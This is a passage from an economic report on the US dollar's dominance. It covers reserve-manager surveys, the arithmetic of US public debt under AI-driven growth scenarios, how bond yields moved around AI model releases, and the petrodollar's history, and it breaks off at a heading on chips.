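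2. The bank that takes these deposits now owes dollars and wants borrowers who will repay in dollars. Because the deposits are cheap, it can offer dollar loans on better terms than rupiah loans.
3. A furniture exporter takes a dollar loan to save on interest. If its sales were in rupiah or euros, a rise in the dollar could make the debt unpayable. It therefore sets its export prices in dollars.
4. Foreign households that buy the furniture now face more prices in dollars, which gives them a reason to save in dollars too.

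Suppose a dollar loan is one percentage point cheaper than a rupiah loan after allowing for expected changes in the exchange rate. A firm with $10 million of debt saves $100,000 a year by borrowing in dollars. If it borrows in rupiah instead because it dislikes American policy, it alone pays the extra $100,000, and its choice has almost no effect on anyone else.

The circle also helps explain why central banks hold dollars. If Indonesian banks owe dollars to their depositors, the central bank needs dollars to rescue them in a panic, since it can print only rupiah. In this account, private borrowing and trade create the need for reserves, and selling some of the reserves doesn't remove that need.

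Currency trading also reinforces the dollar's dominance. With 20 currencies, trading every pair directly would take 190 markets. If everyone trades through the dollar, 19 are enough, and each is busier. Busier markets have lower trading costs, which attract more traders. The settlement system adds to this advantage. Large banks settle many of their trades through CLS, which pays out one side of a currency trade only when the other side has paid in. It handles 18 currencies, and Schenk points out that the renminbi is not one of them. For most currencies, banks either trade through the dollar or accept the risk that their counterparty fails after they have paid.

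### Why the switch can be sudden

The feedback that keeps a currency dominant can also speed up its fall. Suppose a bank moving $100 saves 10 cents if everyone else uses the same currency, 5 cents if half do, and so on in proportion. If 90% use the dollar and 10% use a rival, the dollar saves the bank 9 cents and the rival saves it 1 cent, which gives the dollar an 8-cent advantage.

If the rival slowly improves in other respects, perhaps because it pays better interest or carries less risk of sanctions, no bank moves while that improvement is worth less than 8 cents, and the dollar's share stays at 90%. Once it is worth slightly more, the first banks leave. The dollar's advantage falls to 6 cents when its share reaches 80%, and to 4 cents at 70%, so the remaining banks have an ever stronger reason to follow. A currency can therefore hold a stable market share for years and still be close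 to losing its position.

Real users switch currencies at different points. A Vietnamese importer that buys mostly from China gains more from using renminbi than a Mexican exporter does, and both have contracts that run for months or years. If users differ enough, the shift is gradual and two currencies remain in use together, as sterling and the dollar did in the 1920s. That experience suggests the network effect in reserves is fairly weak, since a central bank can hold two currencies almost as easily as one. The effect is probably stronger in payments, where a bank can use a currency only if the recipient accepts it. Payments would then start to shift later than reserves but shift faster once they started.

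Sharing the reserve role between currencies may be unstable. Ragnar Nurkse, who studied the interwar system for the League of Nations, thought that having two reserve centres encouraged central banks to move from one to the other at the first sign of trouble. Eichengreen and Flandreau find sharp shifts like this after 1929. But a dominant currency can also lose its holders before any other currency is ready to replace it. In 1931, central banks moved much of their money into gold, and the dollar came under pressure along with sterling.

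### What reserve managers expect

Several organisations ask reserve managers, the officials who invest central banks' reserves, about the dollar's future. OMFIF, a London think tank that works with central banks, surveys reserve managers every year. The News International reported the 2023 results, BusinessWorld's *Central banks eye gold, euro and yuan as dollar dominance wanes* covered the 2025 results, and OMFIF's *Dollar alternatives* (2026) has the latest. The Swiss bank UBS runs a smaller survey, which Financial Investigator's *UBS AM* (2026) summarises. The World Gold Council, the gold industry's trade body, published its own survey in *Perspectives on gold reserves* (2026).

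| Survey | Central banks in the sample | Question | Horizon | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMFIF, 2023 | 75 | Dollar's share of world reserves | 2033 | 54%, down from 58% | The News International |
| OMFIF, 2025 | – | Dollar's share of world reserves | 2035 | 52% on average | BusinessWorld |
| OMFIF, 2026 | – | Plans for their own dollar holdings | 1–2 years | A net 3% plan to cut | OMFIF |
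| OMFIF, 2026 | – | Plans for their own dollar holdings | 10 years | A net 8% plan to cut | OMFIF |
| UBS, 2026 | about 30 | Will the dollar lose its safe-haven status? | "Next years" | 93% say no | Financial Investigator |
| World Gold Council, 2026 | 73 | Dollar's share of total reserves, including gold | 5 years | 74% expect a fall | World Gold Council |

A "net 3%" means that the share of central banks planning to cut their dollar holdings is 3 percentage points larger than the share planning to add to them. Near-term plans have changed more than long-term ones since 2023, when 16% planned to add dollars within two years and 10% planned to cut them, a net 6% in favour of the dollar. The 2026 survey is the first in which more banks plan to cut than to add over two years. The net share planning to cut over ten years has barely changed since 2023, rising from 6% to 8%.

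These percentages weight every institution equally, so a small central bank counts as much as China's. The New York Fed's economists traced the past fall in dollar reserves to a handful of large holders, so a survey could miss the next fall if one or two of them didn't take part. Central banks that hold many dollars also have a reason to keep any plans to sell private, because announcing them would lower the price.

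In the UBS survey, 42% of respondents had reduced or planned to reduce their exposure to American assets, yet the average dollar holding rose from 56% to 59% of reserves. Only about 30 central banks took part, so a change in which banks answered could explain the rise. The survey also found that 61% expected demand for the dollar and for American government debt to stagnate, with interest rates slowly rising. Stagnant demand would be a problem for the government because its borrowing is growing.

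Opinions about the dollar have moved much more than holdings have. The Star's *UBS survey* (2023) reported that 48% of about 40 central banks expected a system built around the dollar, the euro and the renminbi within five years. Two years later, finews.asia's *UBS AM* put the comparable figure at 31%, slightly below the 35% who expected diversification to stay centred on the dollar. Central Banking's *Trends in reserve management* (2026), a survey of 101 central banks, found that 33% expected American bonds to do better than those of other large economies, down from 71% two years earlier.

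The World Gold Council's question counts gold as part of reserves, so it is the one on which the dollar's share could most easily fall. Gold had reached 27% of official reserves by the end of 2025, according to European Central Bank figures that the Miami Herald reported. If the dollar makes up 57% of the rest, its share of all reserves is about 42%. A 20% rise in the gold price would reduce that to 39.5%, even if no central bank sold any dollars.

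### How the 2023 forecast has done

OMFIF's 2023 and 2025 averages are the only answers in the table that give both a number and a date. A forecasting question with a clear resolution rule would also specify which quarter's IMF figure settles it and how to treat exchange rates and later revisions.

If the dollar's share fell steadily from 58% in mid-2023 to the 54% that reserve managers expected in mid-2033, it would drop 0.4 percentage points a year and reach 56.8% in June 2026. The IMF's figure for that month was 56.70%, so their forecast has been almost exactly right so far.

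Some of that is luck. The dollar's weakness in 2025 lowered its share of reserves without any sales, and the IMF has changed its method since the survey. The respondents had also mostly extended the existing trend, as OMFIF's managing director said at the time, and nothing in the next three years broke it. Their forecast for the renminbi looks worse. They expected it to rise from about 3% of reserves to 6% by 2033, but in UBS's newest survey the respondents' own average ten-year target was only 4.1%, down from 5.9% a year earlier.

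Forecasters who extend a trend do well until the trend breaks. Mühleisen (2025) recalls in *The dollar's role in the fight for US primacy* that the British at the end of the nineteenth century did not expect the dollar to displace the pound within a generation.

### Persistence, dilution or a break

The main argument that the dollar will stay dominant is that it has no good alternative. The euro area has no common government debt on the scale of US Treasury securities, China controls the movement of money across its border, and gold pays no interest. The economist Eswar Prasad has argued since *The Dollar Trap* (2014) that even crises that start in the United States can drive investors into dollars, as in 2008, because they have no better place to put their money. In such crises the Federal Reserve lends dollars to other central banks, which gives banks in those countries another reason to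 rely on the dollar.

Schenk adds that sterling's retreat needed careful cooperation among central banks, and that Washington is unlikely to help a rival currency as Britain helped the dollar. But in the history she describes, cooperation also slowed sterling's decline and prevented a rush to sell. Without such cooperation, a retreat from the dollar might be less likely to start, but it would have less to slow it down.

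Forecasters who expect the dollar's dominance to erode slowly accept most of the arguments that it will last, but think its advantages are shrinking. In *Our Dollar, Your Problem* (2025), Kenneth Rogoff argues that the dollar's reach peaked about a decade ago and that it will lose ground to the renminbi and the euro while remaining the leading currency. He blames American debt, sanctions, and political pressure on the Federal Reserve. Mühleisen, a former IMF official, also expects the dollar to weaken gradually, even if American policy goes badly wrong, because no other currency could replace it quickly.

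Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Miao Yanliang, chief economist at the Chinese investment bank CICC. In *هيمنة الدولار لم تنته بعد* ("The dollar's dominance is not over yet"), Miao (2026) distinguishes dollar cash and short-term Treasuries, which investors still prize, from long-term Treasuries. Investors used to accept a lower return on long-term Treasuries because they were safe and easy to sell. Since 2020 the return investors give up has shrunk sharply and at times disappeared. Between May 2025 and April 2026, foreign official institutions sold a net $18 billion of long-term Treasuries and $33 billion of US agency bonds, but bought $121 billion of American shares and $49 billion of corporate bonds and other assets. Overall, they put a net $119 billion into the United States while moving away from government debt.

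Massimiliano Castelli, who heads strategy for official institutions at UBS's asset management arm, sets out four scenarios for the dollar. In the baseline, the dollar stays dominant and central banks diversify at the margins. The others are a system with several strong currencies, a world split into blocs with their own payment systems, and a sudden loss of confidence in American assets. Castelli gives no probabilities, but thinks any larger shift is more likely to come through a crisis than gradually. In OMFIF's *Dollar dominance*, Castelli describes reserve managers who increasingly doubt American institutions but keep their portfolios in dollars, and a crisis could lead them to sell.

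In 2009, Eichengreen and Flandreau considered such a rush out of the dollar. They thought that the euro was a ready alternative, and that if both currencies were in trouble, central banks would buy shares rather than gold, which was already expensive and had lost its old status. The euro area's debt crisis began within months, and the euro's share of reserves is lower now than it was then. Central banks did buy shares, but they also bought a great deal of gold. By the end of 2025, gold made up 27% of their reserves and Treasuries 22%. Central banks can move into gold even if no other currency is ready to replace the dollar, so the lack of a rival currency protects the dollar less than it did in 2009.

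Slow dilution of the dollar's dominance is the best-supported forecast for the next ten years. It fits two decades of data and the mechanisms that tie borrowing to trade, and most reserve managers expect it. OMFIF's *Central banks turn to gold over the dollar* (2025) reports that the vast majority of reserve managers it surveyed thought the dollar would still make up more than half of reserves over the coming decade. A sudden break is less likely, but nobody has a good way to estimate its probability, because the one clear example came in the Great Depression and surveys of cautious officials are badly suited to predicting panics.

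### What these forecasts say about AI and leverage

None of these forecasts models AI. The UBS survey mentions it only as a reason to expect high returns from American technology shares. Mühleisen speculates that AI surveillance might one day let China open its markets to foreign investors while keeping its own citizens' money at home. Miao considers whether trade in AI could support the dollar as the oil trade once did, creating an "AI dollar", but doubts it. Miao also doubts that faster growth from AI would by itself settle worries about American debt. Neither Mühleisen nor Miao estimates the size of these effects. The forecast of 52% in 2035 therefore assumes, in effect, that the world economy will change about as fast as it has in recent decades. It will be of little use if AI speeds up growth or causes a financial crisis before then.

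Even a perfect forecast of the dollar's share of reserves would be a poor guide to its leverage, as sterling's history shows. In 1956 sterling still made up more than 60% of the sterling area's reserves. When Britain and France invaded Egypt that year to retake the Suez Canal, the United States blocked Britain's access to IMF money, and Britain had to withdraw. Other countries' sterling reserves gave Britain no protection because they were debts it could not afford to repay.

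The dollar's early history shows the same gap between dominance and leverage. In the early 1950s, when the dollar's lead was already large, the United States froze the dollars of Chinese entities linked to the Communist Party. Schenk recounts that Britain placed no such limits on sterling, so China used more sterling in its trade. The dollar's overall position hardly changed, but China could bear the freeze more easily because it had another currency to use.

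Much of the infrastructure behind today's leverage was also built after the dollar took the lead. New York's banks launched the clearing house CHIPS only in 1970. British banks had considered clearing dollars in London the year before, but dropped the idea because they thought most of the benefit would go to the big New York banks. If they had gone ahead, the dollar might be just as dominant now, but with more of its payments settling outside the United States.

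To forecast the dollar's leverage, forecasters would have to ask banks in a country such as the Emirates how much of their foreign business they could keep, and with whom, if Washington cut them off. The banks' answers could change greatly even if the dollar's share of reserves stayed between 50% and 60%.

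## Would growth from AI secure the public debt on which the dollar rests?

Growth from AI would probably slow the rise of US public debt, but in most published simulations the debt keeps rising. Those simulations assume that AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point to yearly growth. If AI added far more, the outcome would depend on how much interest rates rose, and economists disagree widely about that.

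### Why the dollar needs trusted Treasuries

Anyone who does a lot of business in dollars needs a place to keep them. A central bank with $200 billion can't leave it all in commercial banks that might fail, so it buys Treasuries, which it can sell by the billion at close to the quoted price. Banks also pledge Treasuries as collateral when they borrow dollars overnight. If holders stopped trusting Treasuries, dollars would become riskier to hold and more expensive to borrow, and firms would have a reason to trade in another currency.

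The United States borrows in a currency it issues, so it need never run out of money to pay its debts. The more likely danger is that a heavily indebted government presses the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates low and lets inflation reduce the real value of the debt, which would hurt foreign holders almost as much as a default. Financial leverage would weaken more slowly. A bank in Istanbul would still need its New York accounts at first, but over the years it would do less of its business in dollars and have less to lose by defying Washington.

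Miao found that the premium investors pay for the safety of long-term Treasuries has shrunk since 2020. Somogyi, Wallen and Xu (2025) argue in *What Treasury Auctions Reveal About Investor Demand* that investors' bids for new debt show this decline. Ma (2026), in *The explosion of U.S. debt is wiping out the 'safety premium'*, reports an IMF warning that rising debt is the cause. In *America's Risky Debt*, the finance professor Hanno Lustig (2026) writes that the Federal Reserve and financial regulators still treat Treasuries as safe even as the premium shrinks.

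### One year of debt arithmetic

Economists measure public debt against GDP, because a larger economy can carry more of it. Let *d* be debt as a share of GDP, *i* the average interest rate on the debt, *g* the growth rate of GDP (both including inflation), and *p* the primary deficit, which is the government's deficit before interest payments, also as a share of GDP. Next year's debt is then

*d* × (1 + *i*) / (1 + *g*) + *p*

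Interest raises the ratio of debt to GDP and economic growth lowers it, so if the interest rate equals the growth rate, the two effects cancel and the ratio rises each year by the primary deficit as a share of GDP.

The United States now has public debt of roughly 101% of GDP, pays average interest of about 3.2% on it, and runs a primary deficit of about 2.8% of GDP. Suppose GDP grows by 4%, from $100 to $104.

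1. The government starts with $101 of debt and owes $3.23 in interest, which makes $104.23.
2. It borrows another $2.91 to cover the primary deficit (2.8% of $104), which makes $107.14.
3. Dividing by the new GDP of $104 gives 103.0%, so the ratio has risen by two points.

Half a point of extra growth would bring the debt ratio to 102.5%. Interest matters at least as much. If the average interest rate on the debt rose to 4.3%, about what the government has recently paid on new ten-year debt, the ratio would reach 104.1%. Repeating the first calculation for ten years gives 121%, close to the 120% that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects for 2036.

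A little extra growth changes the ratio of debt to GDP only slightly in a single year but much more over decades, mainly because it also changes the primary deficit.

### Why growth improves the budget

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that anyone who owns a Treasury bond is betting on productivity. Faster growth raises tax revenue at once, while much of federal spending hardly reacts. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending (mostly pensions and health care) by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect.

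Revenue grows faster than GDP because rising incomes push more income into higher tax brackets, an effect called "bracket creep". Under a tax of 10% on the first $50,000 of income and 20% on the rest, someone earning $100,000 pays $15,000. If their income rises by 10%, their tax rises by 13%, to $17,000. The real effect is much weaker because payroll and corporate taxes mostly have flat rates. Kung and colleagues derive a revenue elasticity of 1.07 from the CBO's figures, meaning that revenue grows 1.07% when GDP grows 1%. One passage of their article gives 1.53, and some later accounts repeat that number.

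An extra half point of annual productivity growth makes GDP about 16% higher after 30 years. If revenue starts at 18% of GDP, a revenue elasticity of 1.07 raises that share by 0.2 percentage points, and one of 1.53 raises it by about 1.5 points. The lower elasticity is better supported. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites a CBO projection that such growth would raise revenue's share of GDP by just 0.14 points after three decades, which implies an elasticity of about 1.05.

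Faster growth would reduce the debt relative to GDP mainly by lowering spending as a share of GDP. The cost of Medicare, the public health insurance for retirees, depends far more on the number of old people than on GDP. Social Security, the state pension, rises with wages until a worker retires and then only with prices, so its cost lags behind GDP. Kung and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in GDP raises that cost by 0.25% in the first decade and by about 0.8% after 30 years. Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth would leave the debt 39 points of GDP lower after three decades, with 30 of those points coming from lower spending relative to GDP and two from higher revenue.

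The gain is politically fragile because it requires Congress to let pensions fall behind wages and the budgets for defence, roads and schools shrink relative to the economy. Congress has rarely done so. Dynan and colleagues point out that revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP in six decades, and defence spending has shown none in three. They warn that the improvement may be partly illusory.

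### What the growth would be worth to bondholders

Kung and colleagues also estimate how much investors are betting on distant surpluses. In their model, government debt is worth the present value of all future primary surpluses, just as a company is worth the present value of its future profits. But the CBO projects primary deficits for decades, so the surpluses of the next 30 years have a present value of minus $12.5 trillion. Investors still pay $32.1 trillion for the debt. To reconcile the two figures, they assume that surpluses after 2055 are worth $44.6 trillion today.

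With 0.1 percentage points of extra growth, the figure for the first 30 years improves to minus $11.2 trillion. The value of the later surpluses barely changes, because higher interest rates cancel the benefit of a larger economy. The debt is therefore worth $1.3 trillion more. Half a percentage point of extra growth raises the value of the debt by $6.5 trillion and leaves the debt at 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. If interest rates didn't rise with growth, the gains would be about twice as large.

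These figures describe how the value of the debt would change, but they are little help in judging whether the debt is sound to begin with. Its entire market value depends on a correction after 2055 that nobody has legislated. Even if AI added half a percentage point to growth, the first 30 years would still be in deficit overall.

The effect on interest rates also looks too big. Kung and colleagues say that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth, if markets fully priced it in, would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* (2025), by two of the same economists and Roberto Gómez-Cram, measures how yields react to the cost of new legislation and finds that a lasting deficit increase of 1% of GDP raises the ten-year yield by 6.75 basis points. At that rate, a 70-basis-point fall would take a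 lasting deficit cut of about 10% of GDP, but the extra growth cuts the deficit by only around 0.1% of GDP in the first decade. The benefit grows later, and investors may react less to a single bill in Congress than to a lasting change in growth, but those differences would have to explain a roughly hundredfold gap.

### What yields do when new models appear

In the standard theory, good news about growth raises interest rates. People who expect to be richer save less and borrow more, so lenders can charge more. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) first examined AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term bond yields fell instead. They read this as a sign that investors expected lower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity.

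Their updated version of July 2026 covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They track yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and also from 15 before to 15 after. Yields fell by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities. To check whether chance could explain the fall, they drew random dates within each year 5,000 times and measured yields around those. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the result is significant at the 5% level for the shorter window (p = 0.039) but not for the longer one (p = 0.132).

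The paper also sorts the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the expected date of general AI moved closer, and changed little around the other 13, where it moved further away. Investors seem to respond to the pace of AI progress, but the paper no longer commits to one explanation of why they respond by buying bonds.

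The size of the effect is hard to explain under their original interpretation. In their simplest model, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points for all 30. That would mean investors had stopped expecting most of the growth that rich countries normally achieve. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found a similar puzzle in the earlier data, which implied that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 had pushed long-term yields 1.5 percentage points below where they would otherwise have been.

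Kung and colleagues propose that yields fall because AI makes the government's debt safer by improving its budget. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with credit default swaps, which pay out if the government defaults. If AI news made the debt safer, the swaps should get cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern. The test is only partial, because Kung and colleagues expect much of the benefit to come through lower inflation, which the swaps don't cover. But yields on inflation-protected Treasuries also fell, which lower expected inflation can't explain.

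Two other explanations don't involve the budget. AI may enrich people who own shares while workers who rely on wages grow more anxious and buy safe bonds. Or the rich, who save a larger share of their income, may put part of their gains into Treasuries. In both cases AI would lower the government's borrowing costs without improving its finances in any other way.

The neutral interest rate is the inflation-adjusted short-term rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slackens. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that neither news about AI nor news about the budget explains the rise. Markets do react to new AI models, but those reactions are too hard to interpret to show whether AI will secure the debt.

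### How far modest growth would go

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of about five, even among cautious economists. *The silent wager* (Bales 2026), a paper from the German state development bank KfW, collects several. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is 0.064 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The CBO assumes 0.1 points, while the Dallas Fed and Goldman Sachs expect 0.3. Acemoglu based his estimate on what models could do at the time, so it is probably too low now. However, Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years despite many new technologies. AI may partly replace older sources of growth that are running out.

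Bales simulates American debt with no extra growth from AI and with an extra 0.2 or 0.4 percentage points, keeping the interest rate at 4.3%. The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, studies a shorter period, as described in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The lab assumes that productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the last decade.

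| Study | Effect of AI | Debt, % of GDP | Year | Debt without that effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bales | +0.2 points of growth | 161 | 2056 | 185 |
| Bales | +0.4 points of growth | 139 | 2056 | 185 |
| Bales | +0.4 points, and yields fall by 1.2 points | 113 | 2056 | 185 |
| Dynan and colleagues | +0.5 points of productivity growth | 136 | 2056 | 175 |
| Kung and colleagues | +0.5 points of productivity growth | 124 | 2055 | 172 |
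| Yale Budget Lab | Productivity surge, full employment | 100 | 2035 | 118 |
| Yale Budget Lab | Same surge, lost jobs, modest aid | 108 | 2035 | 118 |
| Yale Budget Lab | Same surge, lost jobs, generous aid | 112 | 2035 | 118 |

The last column differs across studies, partly because the CBO's projection already includes 0.1 points of growth from AI, which Bales removed. Dynan and colleagues expect Congress to let most other spending grow with the economy after the first decade, which is the main reason they find a smaller benefit than Kung and colleagues from the same growth. Bales considers the third row an extreme case because it requires yields to fall by 30 basis points for each tenth of a point of growth.

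Only the Yale scenario with full employment keeps the debt near today's level. In the other two, some people lose their jobs and stop looking for work. If each of them gets $5,500 a year, roughly today's unemployment benefit, more than 40% of the improvement disappears. If each gets $42,000, the average value of retirement benefits, two thirds disappears.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in the Brookings paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, model a once-in-a-generation surge in growth that cuts the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion. Harris and colleagues find that side effects could cancel more than half of the saving. These include displaced workers, lower taxes on capital, higher interest rates, and two effects that most studies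 leave out: AI may help people live longer, which would raise the cost of pensions and health care, and it may start an arms race.

### Taxing machines less than people

The United States taxes wages more heavily than profits. The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, while companies pay 21% on their profits and investors pay at most 23.8% on long-term capital gains, according to *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (Axios, 2026). If a law firm replaces an associate with software, part of the associate's salary becomes profit for the firm and its software supplier, and the government usually collects less tax on it.

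A second Yale analysis estimates that if GDP grew by 3.3% a year and workers' share of income fell, federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher than the CBO projects, about a tenth of that year's projected $2.2 trillion deficit. According to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), the gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their present share. The decline in workers' share would easily outweigh bracket creep, lowering the revenue elasticity from slightly above 1 to about one half.

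The think tank ITIF doubts that AI threatens the tax base. It calculates that total revenue would drop only if workers' share of income fell from 57% to about 52% in a single year, whereas the average fall over the past 73 years has been 0.1% a year. This is a good reason to doubt that revenue will shrink, but stable or slowly growing revenue would not be enough to secure the debt, which is already rising.

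Congress could raise taxes on capital, and might well want to if AI were destroying jobs. But its record suggests a risk that it would cut taxes instead. In 2001 the CBO projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion, and the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 helped to turn them into deficits within a few years. Kung and colleagues note that governments face strong pressure to cut taxes after a windfall but almost none to raise them after a disappointment.

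### Borrowing to build data centres

The costs of AI come before its benefits. Bales puts the planned investment of the five largest American technology companies at about $650 billion in 2026, up from $227 billion in 2024. The companies now borrow part of that money, often for decades, by selling bonds to the same insurers and pension funds that buy long-term Treasuries. The government may have to offer a higher yield to compete for these buyers.

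AI investment may already be raising the government's borrowing costs. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt by early June. In May, 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007, which analysts attributed partly to the investment boom and partly to inflation above 4% and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. The bond manager PIMCO broke down the rise in yields and attributed most of it to expected short-term rates. It thought heavy borrowing for AI was more likely to raise yields slowly over the coming years than to explain that jump.

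Nobody has yet isolated the effect of AI borrowing on yields, and it may be small so far. But any upward pressure adds to government borrowing costs that are already high. In late July the ten-year yield touched 4.71% and the 30-year yield closed at 5.17%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Both were well above the average rate on existing debt, so replacing old bonds at those rates raises the government's interest bill, whether or not AI has raised tax revenue by then.

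### If growth became explosive

Some researchers expect AI to add much more than a few tenths of a point to growth. Blockworks' *The AI bull case for bonds* cites the research group Epoch AI as suggesting that "digital workers" could raise economic growth to 30% a year. The usual rules of thumb weren't meant for growth that fast, but the debt arithmetic still applies, and whether growth would secure the debt depends mostly on interest rates.

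In the simplest textbook model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus γ × growth, where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as they get richer. If γ is 1, each additional percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by one point. If γ is 2, the value Andrews and Farboodi use, it raises the rate by two points. Uncertainty holds rates down, because people who can't tell whether AI will make them rich or poor save more.

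Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from the scale of AI investment that investors should expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk. In their model, the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises by about three percentage points.

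The table applies these possibilities to the earlier example, assuming that real growth rises from 2% to 7%, the government immediately pays the new interest rate on all its debt, and the primary deficit stays at 2.8% of GDP.

| Growth (with 2% inflation) | How interest responds | Interest rate | Debt after one year | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | No change | 3.2% | 103% | 121% |
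| 9% | Rises by 0.5 points | 3.7% | 99% | 84% |
| 9% | Rises as much as growth | 8.2% | 103% | 121% |
| 9% | Rises twice as much as growth | 13.2% | 108% | 181% |

The same boom can shrink the debt or make it grow much faster. The last row is too pessimistic, because existing bonds keep their interest rates until they mature and because spending would probably fall as a share of such a fast-growing economy. With growth of 30%, debt would fall from 101% of GDP to about 82% in a year at today's average interest rate, so even a steep rise in rates might come too late to matter. The worst case is a rise in rates without growth. In the models that Andrews and Farboodi discuss, that could happen if investors came to fear that AI might kill everyone, since they would see little point in saving.

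An AI boom could leave the government fully able to pay its debts and still hurt its bondholders by raising interest rates. If yields rose to 10%, a 30-year bond bought at 5.17% would lose 46% of its market value, and a ten-year bond bought at 4.71% would lose about a third. Central banks hold Treasuries so that they can sell them in an emergency without a large loss, and a bond that can lose nearly half its price is poorly suited to that purpose. Central banks could move into bills that mature within months, which keep their value when rates rise. The government would then have to refinance more of its debt every year, and higher rates would raise its interest costs sooner.

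A crash in long-term bonds would damage the dollar's leverage less than a loss of trust in the government would. Payments rely on bank deposits and short-term assets, which would survive the crash unless losses on the bonds caused the banks that held them to fail. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after a much smaller rise in yields than such a crash would involve.

### If the gains go to China, or to everyone

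All these simulations assume that the growth happens in the United States. If most of it came to China instead, investors around the world would want to put money there, and other borrowers would have to pay higher interest rates to compete. If that raised American rates by one percentage point and left American growth unchanged, debt in the example would reach 131% of GDP after ten years instead of 121%.

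China's controls on the movement of money make this less certain. If households saved much of their new income and state banks invested it abroad, some of it would go into dollar assets and push American interest rates down. China would then finance the debt of a country it was overtaking, much as Britain's rivals once kept balances in London. The larger threat to the dollar's leverage would come from China's greater role in trade and finance, which would give foreign banks a better alternative to the dollar even if Treasuries stayed safe.

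If the gains were spread evenly across countries, interest rates and growth would rise together in most of them, and American, Italian and French debt would all become easier to carry. If this made European government bonds safer, it could ease the shortage of alternatives to Treasuries, and the dollar might lose some of its lead even as the American budget improved.

A productivity boom might also strengthen a country's currency less than past experience suggests. Normally, when a country's exporters become more productive, they pay higher wages. Barbers and teachers, whose productivity hasn't changed, must then earn more too, or they would change jobs. Local services therefore become more expensive, and the country's prices rise relative to those abroad. Economists call this relative rise a real appreciation, and the process by which productivity growth causes it the Balassa–Samuelson effect.

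AI may break that chain by making the services themselves cheaper. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF, models a world in which AI greatly raises productivity in sectors that trade little across borders. If clinics, schools and accountants can do more with the same staff, their prices fall relative to those of exports. The paper finds that this could weaken the usual link between productivity and exchange rates, or even reverse it, though nobody has yet observed this outside the model. If the result holds, a foreign central bank couldn't count on a stronger dollar to make up for losses on its Treasuries during an American boom, and a Chinese boom wouldn't necessarily lift the renminbi.

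## Will the trade in AI and chips be priced, paid and invested in dollars?

Sellers already price most of the world's advanced chips in dollars, and Asian chip exporters put much of what they earn into American shares. The currency of AI services, such as access to models and rented compute, is less settled, because customers can often pay in their own currency or run a free Chinese model. Several analysts expect AI to support the dollar as oil did after 1974. That comparison works fairly well for chips but poorly for AI services. Even a large dollar trade in both would add only modestly to the dollar's financial leverage.

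### How oil supported the dollar

The "petrodollar" arrangement had three steps.

1. Oil sellers set their prices in dollars, so importers everywhere needed dollars.
2. When oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, exporters such as Saudi Arabia earned far more dollars than they could spend.
3. They put the surplus into Treasuries and other American assets, or into Western banks that lent the dollars on.

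The best evidence of a formal deal concerns investment in dollars. History News Network's *Revealed*, which draws on Bloomberg's archival research, describes a secret 1974 understanding that the United States would buy Saudi oil and supply military aid, and the Saudis would put billions of dollars of oil revenue into Treasuries. King Faisal insisted that the purchases stay secret. A public agreement that year set up joint commissions for economic and military cooperation. The political scientist Carla Norrlof (2024) notes that its text covers American efforts to keep Saudi oil production high, and that scholars still dispute whether the petrodollar began as an exchange for American protection.

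A Saudi promise to price oil in dollars is the least well documented part, though many accounts treat it as fact, including Caixin's *德银：“芯片美元”正取代“石油美元”* (2026). Oil companies had mostly used dollars long before 1974, so any promise would have confirmed existing practice. The surpluses came from the price of oil and would have arisen without an agreement.

A commodity can keep its dollar price long after its exporters lose interest in American government debt, as oil has. Khanna (2026), in *From petrodollar to AI dollar*, dates the petrodollar's decline to 2014, when shale production had cut American oil imports and Gulf states were diversifying their investments. Yet about 80% of the oil trade still uses dollars, according to the investment newsletter bepresearch in *The Token Dollar*, while Saudi Arabia ranks only 17th among holders of Treasuries.

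### Chips overtake oil and gas

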